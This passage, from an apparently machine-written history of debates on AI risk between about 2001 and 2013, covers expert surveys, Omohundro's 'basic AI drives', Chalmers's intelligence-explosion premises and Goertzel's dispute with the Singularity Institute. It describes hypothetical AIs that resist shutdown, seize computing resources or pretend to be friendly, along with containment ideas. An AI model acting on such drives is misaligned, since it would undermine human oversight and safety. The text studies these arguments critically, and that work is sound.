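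The later part of the story matches the report much more closely. According to the story, the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea of intelligence arising spontaneously from the internet. They worried mainly about criminals who might use AI to imitate a person's voice or mine data from telephones, machines that take people's jobs, and robots able to kill without a human decision. Mitchell said he had gone to the meeting thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting had made him want to speak out, especially about the vast amounts of personal data collected by companies and others.

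The story also quotes Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' conference. He advised scientists to engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. This fits the panel's plan for outreach, which was meant partly to protect research from public alarm.

Other newspapers spread the more dramatic version. India's *Deccan Herald* printed the story with the subheading "Saving the society from catastrophe". It said that Joy and others found the idea of a singularity plausible and dangerous, where the *New York Times* had said plausible and unnerving. Fortnow thought even the original article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The concern therefore received far more attention than the panelists thought it deserved, and readers could easily have concluded that the profession shared it.

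### Why opinion changed

About five years after the panel, Selman described the panelists' views in a set of lecture slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that they had felt AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist and perhaps exaggerated. By the time of the lecture, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

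Selman's main explanation was that machines were starting to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed methods of reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Even Stanford's prize-winning car of 2005 had, in Selman's words, driven around "blind". He expected that combining perception with all the methods researchers already had would transform the field.

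He also pointed to deep learning. The main ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and nobody had predicted the advance. Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

For these reasons, researchers had changed their minds about how soon controlling intelligent machines would matter. None of the reasons concerned the machines' goals, and nobody had found a flaw in the panel's reasoning about control, which remained unpublished. This suggests that confidence in 2009 had rested largely on slow progress. Selman's remark that nobody foresaw the acceleration is a good reason not to have relied on progress staying slow.

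Selman still saw no agreement on what to do. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because driverless cars need much of it too. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs that monitor them. On one slide he called this "Friendly AI by design" and credited the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The 2009 report of the panel Selman co-chaired never used the term "friendly AI".

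Horvitz followed the panel with a century-long programme at Stanford University, in which a new group of experts would report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the idea to the panel, whose questions he thought too large for a single meeting. He listed eighteen topics, including privacy, the philosophy of mind and the loss of control of AI systems.

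On that topic he was more open than the interim report had been. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. But he still expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he worried that fear might slow or stop valuable research. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. The programme counts as lasting institutional support for studying the concern, though this was only a small part of a much broader project.

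### Asking researchers for numbers

A survey can show the spread of opinion that a joint report hides. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the 1972 survey of computer scientists, which covered dates as well as the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming", according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

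Michie's question did not specify a date, and he did not say how many people answered it. Still, nearly half of the researchers who answered in 1972 thought the danger was at least substantial, which suggests that concern was not limited to outsiders. The AAAI panel attributed such concern to novels and films 37 years later.

Surveys of later meetings gave very different results depending on who attended. In 2006 the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said never and another 41 percent said not for at least fifty years. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop and graduate students with military funding. The words "every aspect" in the question probably made people more cautious.

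Three years later Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI in Washington. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents expected AI to pass a child's school examination first, with an even chance by 2030, and to produce research worthy of a Nobel Prize later, in 2045.

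The respondents included six doctoral students and a patent attorney. AI Impacts points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably self-selected for optimism about how soon it will arrive. The respondents also gave their names, which may have discouraged unpopular answers. One of the surveyors, Ben Goertzel, was trying to build AGI himself and was then the Singularity Institute's director of research.

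The survey's most surprising result was that respondents moved their predicted dates for AGI by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding. A misprint on some forms gave the sum as $1 billion. Respondents especially doubted that concentrating the money on a few approaches would help. If they were right, a lack of money was not what held AGI back, although the later rise of deep learning did depend on enormous spending on computers.

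### Kruel's interviews

From 2011 to about 2012, Alexander Kruel, a reader of LessWrong, interviewed 37 experts by email, including Shane Legg of DeepMind. He asked by what year they thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He told them to assume favorable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe. Twenty gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014).

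The sample is small and mixed. A later dataset includes 27 of the respondents and classifies 10 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers and 4 as something else. AGI researchers were a tiny minority of the profession but more than a third of this group. Kruel told the people he contacted that he was writing for LessWrong, where many readers already took the danger seriously, and some researchers may have declined for that reason. The assumption of good political and economic conditions also makes the estimated dates earlier.

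His question about danger was harder to answer. He asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as an AGI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. This definition covers almost any AGI that people were likely to build, because hardly anybody proves that a large program is safe. But a hasty reader might picture only a careless project, so two people with the same opinion could give different figures.

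The replies ranged from ridicule to fatalism. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin said 0.001, Brandon Rohrer less than 1 percent and Peter Gacs near 1 percent. William Uther thought machines like the Terminator were unlikely to run amok. At the other extreme, Michael Dyer put the chance that people would lose their dominance at 100 percent. He thought humanity would survive only if its "robot masters" decided to keep some people around.

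Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible, but few of the published extracts address the argument about goals. Uther's is about a Terminator that hates people, but the argument applies even to a machine that doesn't, such as Wiener's factory. Kevin Korb came closer to addressing it when he said that anyone able to build an AI at all would have every prospect of building one that behaved reasonably, which resembles what Halevy told *Wired* in 2001.

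J. Storrs Hall, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, thought extinction unlikely but described how it might happen. A military might put an AI in charge of a doomsday device meant as a deterrent, and an enemy might call its bluff. This resembles Wiener's scenario of a machine that decides when to start a nuclear war. Pei Wang refused to give a probability because he thought the word would lose all its mathematical meaning here.

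Researchers who gave answers near 1 percent presumably meant to reassure. But Shulman and colleagues had used the same figure in 2009 to argue that safety research was worth doing, so a person could agree with Gacs about the odds and still support the research.

### Müller and Bostrom

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people and received 170 responses, counting some people more than once because they belonged to more than one group. To avoid terms associated with a particular camp, they asked about a "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that it was impossible to say what a typical human was.

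They surveyed four groups. One had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of its members were critical of grand claims. Another had just attended two conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks. The other two were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most cited living authors in the field.

| Group | Responses | Even chance of the machine by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after it (median) | Extremely good outcome (average) | Existential catastrophe (average) |
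|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 28% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 31% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Across all responses, the median year was 2022 for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent chance of existential catastrophe and a further 13 percent chance of an outcome that was bad overall. Müller and Bostrom therefore reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, and concluded that this was reason enough to study superintelligence before it was too late.

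That headline figure depends heavily on the first two groups in the table, which supplied two thirds of the responses. Both groups had attended events that Müller, or Müller and Bostrom, had organised. They were also far more likely to reply than the Greek researchers or the most cited authors, most of whom would not have known the surveyors. Among the most cited authors, the figure for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 21 percent, including 8 percent for existential catastrophe.

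The invitation said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. This partly defeated the purpose of the neutral wording, because researchers who thought the subject silly had a reason to delete the email. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of how AI had failed.

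Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected the machine later, but three answers are too few to support a conclusion. The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". Only 4 percent gave that answer when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, but 16.5 percent did when asked about a 90 percent chance, so 2075 is too early as a summary of what the whole group believed.

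The table is relevant to the AAAI panel's view that utopia and catastrophe belonged together. People at the AGI conferences gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52 percent, compared with 28 percent among the most cited authors. The group most committed to building AGI was therefore both more hopeful and much more afraid than the leaders of the field. But the leaders still gave an average probability of 8 percent to the end of humanity or something comparable. That is hard to reconcile with "overall comfort", even though the figure assumes that somebody builds the machine and a few high estimates may have raised the average.

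They were more sceptical about speed. Half of them put the chance of superintelligence within two years of a human-level machine at 5 percent or less, and a hard takeoff would be far faster than that. Their scepticism matches the panel's view. The survey also confirms Selman's remark about deep learning. Only 40 percent of all respondents picked neural networks when asked which approaches might contribute most, even though they could choose as many as they liked. More picked cognitive science.

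### Larger samples

Starting in 2016, surveys recruited researchers who had published at leading conferences, regardless of their views on AGI. In that year's survey, the median researcher gave advanced AI a 20 percent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The median researcher also gave an even chance that a version of the intelligence-explosion argument was broadly correct. The question described a feedback loop that made technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, which is much slower than a hard takeoff. Even so, that estimate was far less sceptical than the panel's overall view in 2009. Forty-nine percent of respondents said society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

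*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers and found that by October 2023 that share had risen to 70 percent, while the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5 percent. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

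## Philosophers and textbook authors, 2008 to 2013

The AAAI panel did not give its reasons, but people who took the danger seriously were publishing theirs in academic work. Until then they had argued mostly on websites and mailing lists. In his 2010 article *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers said it was a shame that academics had largely ignored I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and suggested they may have done so because it sounded so speculative.

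Much of the concern reached print in 2008 through two arguments. Stephen Omohundro explained why a machine with a harmless goal might come into conflict with people, and Yudkowsky explained why people find this hard to believe.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) developed his argument from the 2007 Summit that almost any goal would give a self-improving machine drives to protect itself and its goal and to gather resources. He presented the paper at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis in March 2008.

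Omohundro (2009) chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it seems harmless. In the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he warned that without very careful design it would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Being switched off would stop the robot from playing chess, so it has a reason to prevent this. More computers would improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them.

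The argument assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect this. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it gave every outcome a numerical value and chose the action with the highest expected value. Competitors exploit inconsistent firms and animals only where they have found a weakness, but a machine that could rewrite its own program would have a reason to find and remove all its weaknesses.

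The theorem allows any consistent set of preferences, and a robot that prefers to shut down whenever its owner asks is as consistent as one that resists. The chess robot resists because chess is its only goal. The argument therefore shows that simple goals are dangerous in a powerful machine, but not that every rational machine will resist being shut down. Omohundro accepted something close to this in a later chapter, where he wrote that the drives arise unless designers explicitly counteract them, and that they also appear in corporations and political groups with simplistic goals.

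He did not think barriers would be enough. If programmers made the robot averse to changing its own code, it might build a second machine to run the improved code. He also discussed exceptions to the rule that a machine will preserve its goals. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute suggested one, in which a machine gives itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and lets its enemies know so that they are afraid to attack it.

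Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that the paper had provoked hundreds of vitriolic posts on discussion forums. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) criticises the paper as a claim about the kind of AI that already exists. But Omohundro was describing systems powerful enough to predict how their actions would affect the world, including themselves. His claim would be a poor one about an ordinary chess program, which chooses among legal moves, none of which can stop anyone from unplugging it.

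### Yudkowsky on imagining a human mind

Yudkowsky's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", took up 38 pages of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. The chapter included his objection that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with smiling faces. Its main theme was that people think they understand AI because they picture a human mind.

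One of his examples came from old science-fiction magazines, whose covers often showed a monster from space carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that a creature with a different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they expected an AI to resent its makers or feel grateful to them. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but it can use the atoms in your body for something else.

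He thought people misjudged machines' abilities in a similar way, because the difference between a fool and a genius seems enormous to them. Skeptic magazine quotes him asking in 2008 whether AI would cross the gap "from amoeba to village idiot" and then stop at human genius. His argument is a good reason not to expect progress to stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that machines will pass through the human range quickly. Chess programs, for example, took about thirty years to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of the world champion.

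The institute combined the two arguments in a short summary. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) cited Omohundro and expected the danger to come from competition for scarce resources, not from robots rebelling out of "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status". Like Kurzweil in 2009, they warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be friendly.

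They based their hope for a solution on a comparison with Deep Blue. Nobody could have proved in advance that it would beat Kasparov, but anyone who read the program could see that it searched for winning positions. Similarly, they thought, programmers might be able to prove what an AI was trying to do without being able to prove that it would succeed. This assumes that a reader can find the goal in the program. But the behaviour of the large neural networks that came to dominate AI depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can simply read the goal from those numbers.

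### The textbook

Both arguments soon reached students. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a short section called "What if we do succeed?", which considered possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

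The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 2009, had a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. Russell and Norvig listed six concerns, including unemployment and the loss of accountability. The last was that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. They gave that last risk about three pages in a book of more than 1,100. They imagined a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering, whose best course would be to kill everyone as soon as possible, because people find ways to suffer even in paradise.

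They mentioned Omohundro's chess program and described Yudkowsky's approach in more detail. They wrote that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but expect their own designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learned. The task was therefore to create checks and balances that would keep its goals friendly.

Russell and Norvig gave the possibility of losing control of AI only three pages, and the rest of their textbook taught students how to build systems that pursue whatever goal they receive. But they presented it as a technical problem and told readers where to find the arguments, while the AAAI panel's chairs, writing in the same year, had traced the fear to novels and films.

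### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers was well known for his work on consciousness. In an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he broke Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

| Premise | Chalmers's reason | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| People will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human ("AI"), within centuries | The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings. Evolution also produced intelligence without any foresight | The brain may depend on something nobody can copy, or evolution may have needed extraordinary luck |
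| Within decades of that, there will be a machine more intelligent than any human ("AI+") | People can usually improve a method that works, such as a learning program | Human intelligence may be close to a limit, or to the limit of what people can create |
| Within decades of that, there will be a machine as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse ("AI++") | A machine that is better than its designers can design a better machine still | Each improvement may be smaller than the one before |

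Each premise is conditional on there being no obstacle, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought people's choices were the most likely obstacle. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such machines from being built, they agreed that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

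The last premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. If every later generation also gains 10 percent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

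Chalmers defended the thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing helped to design the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance, so a small difference in ability can have large effects. But Turing's computers were not more intelligent than Turing, so the example shows that clever people make better things, not that they make cleverer designers.

He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Slow progress was therefore no objection to his argument, though it was to forecasts like Kurzweil's. But a reader could accept all three premises and still leave the problem to a later generation.

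### Values and intelligence

Chalmers then asked how people could make the outcome good. He thought copies of human brains would be safest because they would start with human values, whose faults are at least familiar. For other machines, he described two goals that seem harmless at first but could lead to bad outcomes. An AI whose goal was to fulfil human values might change those values to make them easier to fulfil. An AI that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human beings would probably not keep them alive in the long run.

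He thought it optimistic to expect the first such machines to be provably friendly, as Yudkowsky wanted, but called this an ideal worth aiming for. He also suggested making early machines averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. Writing in a philosophy journal, he referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise, for a much deeper treatment of these questions. Earlier coverage of the treatise in *Wired* had focused on Yudkowsky's youth and an anonymous insult.

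Chalmers connected the problem to a dispute between David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational person can want anything, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". Yudkowsky had believed something like this as a teenager. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and anyone who shares his doubt has a reason to work on a machine's values rather than simply trust its intelligence.

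He also accepted much of Kurzweil's case against containment from the 2009 Summit. But he still thought it would be safer to put early, weaker machines in a simulated world than in robot bodies, provided they learned as little as possible about people.

### Twenty-six replies

The journal published 26 commentaries, including nine by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers. Chalmers answered them in a 2012 article, *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, about four endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Three of these seven dealt with his premises in detail. He was counting his own critics, but he named them, so readers could check his count.

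One of the three was Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale. In *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, he objected that if each improvement is much smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the objection logically but leaves open whether anyone could keep building such generations, which McDermott doubted. Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis.

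A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley parodied Good's argument by reasoning that a superteacher could train even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". This does not happen, partly because pupils have human brains, which limit how much each generation can improve. Machines might escape that limit by redesigning themselves, but Good's argument needs the extra assumption that they can.

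Others questioned whether the word "intelligence" had a definite meaning. In a post published by the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's printed article defined them by comparison with humans. It also restated the argument so that it applied to any ability, such as programming, that helps a machine create machines with more of that ability.

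*The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) is mostly about Chalmers himself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett praised the clarity of Chalmers's article but read it as a mystery story and "a cunningly devised intellectual trap". He proposed seven motives for Chalmers's views on consciousness, including faith and fame, none of which bears on whether machines can improve themselves. His one objection to the argument was that any human measure of intelligence would be biased towards human abilities. He also thought people's dependence on the internet deserved more attention than the singularity. Chalmers answered that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

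Only three of the 26 commentaries focused on how to make the outcome good. The economist Robin Hanson wanted people to rely on laws and contracts, as older generations do with younger ones, and thought it mattered less whether machines shared human values. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer machines much more powerful than themselves, or that such machines would have any reason to respect human law. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than people that would stop anyone from building a more advanced one until the risks were better known. Chalmers expected this to be harder to build than an ordinary machine of equal intelligence, so it might come too late. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote about confining AI systems.

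According to a university's record, *The Singularity* has been cited 427 times and encouraged philosophers of mind to take the subject more seriously. But most commentators discussed whether the singularity would happen, or what it would mean for consciousness and personal identity, and few discussed friendliness.

### A book with its critics inside

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, included replies directly after the chapters they criticised. Of the 19 chapters after the introduction, 17 had at least one reply. Staff of the Singularity Institute wrote or co-wrote three of the chapters, and Omohundro wrote another. The part on scepticism opened with the AAAI panel's interim report.

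Yudkowsky contributed a shorter version of his 2008 chapter, and Colin Allen, the philosopher of machine ethics, replied to it. Yudkowsky had advised designers not to choose the wrong goal or assume that a system would work in conditions where it had not been tested. Allen agreed, but compared the advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He had first heard the story about the neural network and the tanks more than 25 years earlier. He also noted that the chapter cited nothing after 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines.

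Allen's best point was that engineers modify existing designs and test them repeatedly, so the risks depend on which designs they start from. A superintelligence developed from driverless cars might fail differently from one developed from military robots, and a system that reasons from explicit rules might fail differently from one that learns. Yudkowsky had asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how anyone would build one. Allen engaged with the argument and identified a real gap, because Friendly AI researchers had mostly imagined programs with explicit goals, while the systems that later became powerful learned their behaviour from data. But he did not dispute that a powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and repeated testing helps only if people are still able to try again after a failure.

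In their chapter "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, since both are momentous, remote in time and unseen. They found neither a proof nor good enough evidence for the singularity, and concluded that its believers were fideists, people whose belief rests on faith, who should probably not be taken seriously in science and engineering. They did not claim that the singularity would never happen.

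The title criticizes the believers, but the chapter also disputes Chalmers's premise that people will build human-level AI. The three argued that this is not certain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute replied that they had given no good reason to think so. Even if they were right, an uncertain premise can still be probable. Chalmers had estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than half, which does not require faith. Wanting to prepare for a 1 percent chance requires even less belief that it will happen.

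In his reply, Vinge wrote that proof is rarely available outside mathematics, so people planning for the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Bringsjord and colleagues had proposed one such sign, a program that could write another program from a simple mathematical description of what it should compute. Vinge thought this sounded feasible with the computers of 2012, and AI systems now do it routinely.

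### Price and Dechter

In January 2013 the *New York Times* published *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), by Huw Price, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge. Price described sharing a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price was less pessimistic, but he was setting up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and Martin Rees.

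Price argued that human intelligence is an accident of biology, limited by such things as the width of the birth canal and a diet of about 1,000 calories a day. People dominate other species because of their intelligence, and machines without those limits might surpass it. When critics said that computers would never truly think, Price replied that what matters is whether computers can control the environment better than people do. An automated furniture factory that cannot do philosophy could still take resources that people need to survive if, like Wiener's bottle factory, it had a badly chosen goal.

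He conceded that AI might be beyond human ability for the foreseeable future, but asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren's lives on it. He also repeated Tallinn's comparison of preparing for the danger to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when an accident is unlikely. This supports research into the risk, but is little help in deciding which research would be useful.

The friendly AI community was pleased by the attention but unimpressed by the response. *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a post on its forum LessWrong, found nothing new in the essay and complained that all the newspaper's readers who commented had missed the point.

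Dechter (2013), an AI researcher, replied to the essay three days after it appeared, in a post on a research group's blog titled *Is AI scary?*. He wrote that he was "not remotely worried". He had spent many months working on a partly evolutionary AI algorithm, and thought this gave him an informed view of AI's prospects. He chose to respond to Price's claim that people could learn how to build intelligence by studying the brain, rather than explain his own pessimism about AI.

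Dechter's experience was good evidence that building intelligent machines was hard in 2013, but much weaker evidence about how long it would stay hard. Price's argument did not require AI to arrive soon. When Dechter wrote, the neural network results that began the deep learning boom were only a few months old.

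## Two groups building general AI: OpenCog and DeepMind

Dechter was working on a single algorithm and saw nothing in it to fear, but a few groups were openly trying to build AGI. The leaders of two of them knew the arguments for friendly AI well. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project started in 2008 with money from the Singularity Institute. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and met an early investor through the institute's Summit. Goertzel thought the institute greatly exaggerated the danger, while Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but both kept trying to build AGI.

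### The institute helps to pay for an AGI

As early as 2000, Yudkowsky tried to talk Goertzel out of building AGI. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in New York and suggested that it stop, or at least think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create his own AGI. Goertzel saw this as a contradiction, but Yudkowsky expected somebody to build AGI before long, so he had a reason both to discourage builders who ignored friendliness and to plan to build one himself.

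Eight years later the institute was paying for Goertzel's work. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) says that the institute and his company Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project that began with some of Novamente's software. He does not give the sum. He became the institute's director of research, but OpenCog was the only research he directed. His ties to the institute weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its head. The institute then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed as an adviser.

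OpenCog combined several methods in one system, including one part that reasoned with probabilities and another that learned small programs. In 2012 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about half of the design. He expected the finished system to resemble a gifted but very uneven child that people would have to teach about the world and itself.

The institute's support for this project is surprising. Yudkowsky had given up his own plan to start writing code in 2002, and his chapter warning that AI could destroy humanity was published in the same year that OpenCog received the money.

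### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel described OpenCog on his blog, and readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with attacks. One wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel responded with an essay arguing against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

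He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case and needed careful handling, but he objected to the claim that extinction was likely. He had looked for a clear argument for that claim and found none, so he put one together from what people at the institute had told him or written.

| Premise, as Goertzel reconstructed it | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people | Plausible, but great intelligence may tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings |
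| Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them | Values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they are fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before a machine has plainly matched a highly intelligent person, and progress up to that point will be fairly gradual |
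| A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly AGI | Nobody knows the odds, which depend on features of the AGI that experiments will help to identify |

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion would follow if all four premises were true. His most effective objection was to how the first premise was used, saying that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with goals that looked friendly and a roughly human way of thinking, then raise it carefully and make it part of society.

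He had made this point to Anna Salamon, who gave a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. As he remembers it, she retreated to saying that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high. That justifies caution, but not the prediction that an AGI would almost surely kill everyone. The argument about goals, however, doesn't depend on minds being random, since Wiener's factory owner chose his machine's purpose deliberately and still chose badly.

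Goertzel's answer about values is less convincing. Human values have changed a great deal, but the people who held them always had human brains, so we can learn little from that history about a machine that works differently. One reader also thought Goertzel had misunderstood the main worry, which was that programmers would never get human values into the machine in the first place because they underestimate how complicated those values are. Another reader pointed out that what you can teach a mind depends on the kind of mind it is. For example, a tiger may bite off its keeper's arm after years of affectionate care.

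### Proof, or practice

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a program applies to the physical computer running it only if the laws of physics are as people believe, and physicists have revised those laws before. The proof would also need an exact definition of safety, but people know their values mostly through experience and cannot write them down precisely. And he suspected that any machine that could become highly intelligent on a realistic computer would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computing power.

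The large neural networks that came later support his suspicion, since even their developers cannot predict everything they will do. But the lack of a proof is no reason to go without precautions. As another reader wrote, there are many options between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof, which could contain as many mistakes as the program itself.

Goertzel wanted developers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause development, or build the "AI Nanny" that he later proposed in his commentary on Chalmers.

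One critic compared an AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in situations nobody has tested. An AGI might be able to repair its own bugs, but only those it regarded as bugs. A well-behaved robot butler would therefore show only that the design works for robot butlers. Developers could not safely test the dangerous situations, in which the machine is powerful enough to resist correction. Goertzel's plan also has no way to make everybody wait while humanity decides. He admitted that "nasty people" might misuse the early systems or rush to build a superhuman one, and this worried him more than a hard takeoff.

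He thought delaying AGI would also do harm, because many people die every day and he expected advanced AGI to help cure diseases and extend life. So he answered the Holocaust comparison by saying that those who avoided building AGI were "killing my grandma".

The deaths caused by delaying AGI can be roughly estimated. About 55 million people died in 2010, out of a world population of nearly 7 billion. If AGI prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 55 million deaths, about 0.8 percent of everyone alive. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, it would save more of these people than would die because of it. The case for safety is far stronger if future generations are counted. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million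 years. Goertzel could reply that a year's delay might not lower the risk at all, and he did think AGI would help people survive the dangers of other technologies. His argument about deaths from delay therefore depends on his doubts about what safety research could achieve in advance.

### How fast a takeoff could be

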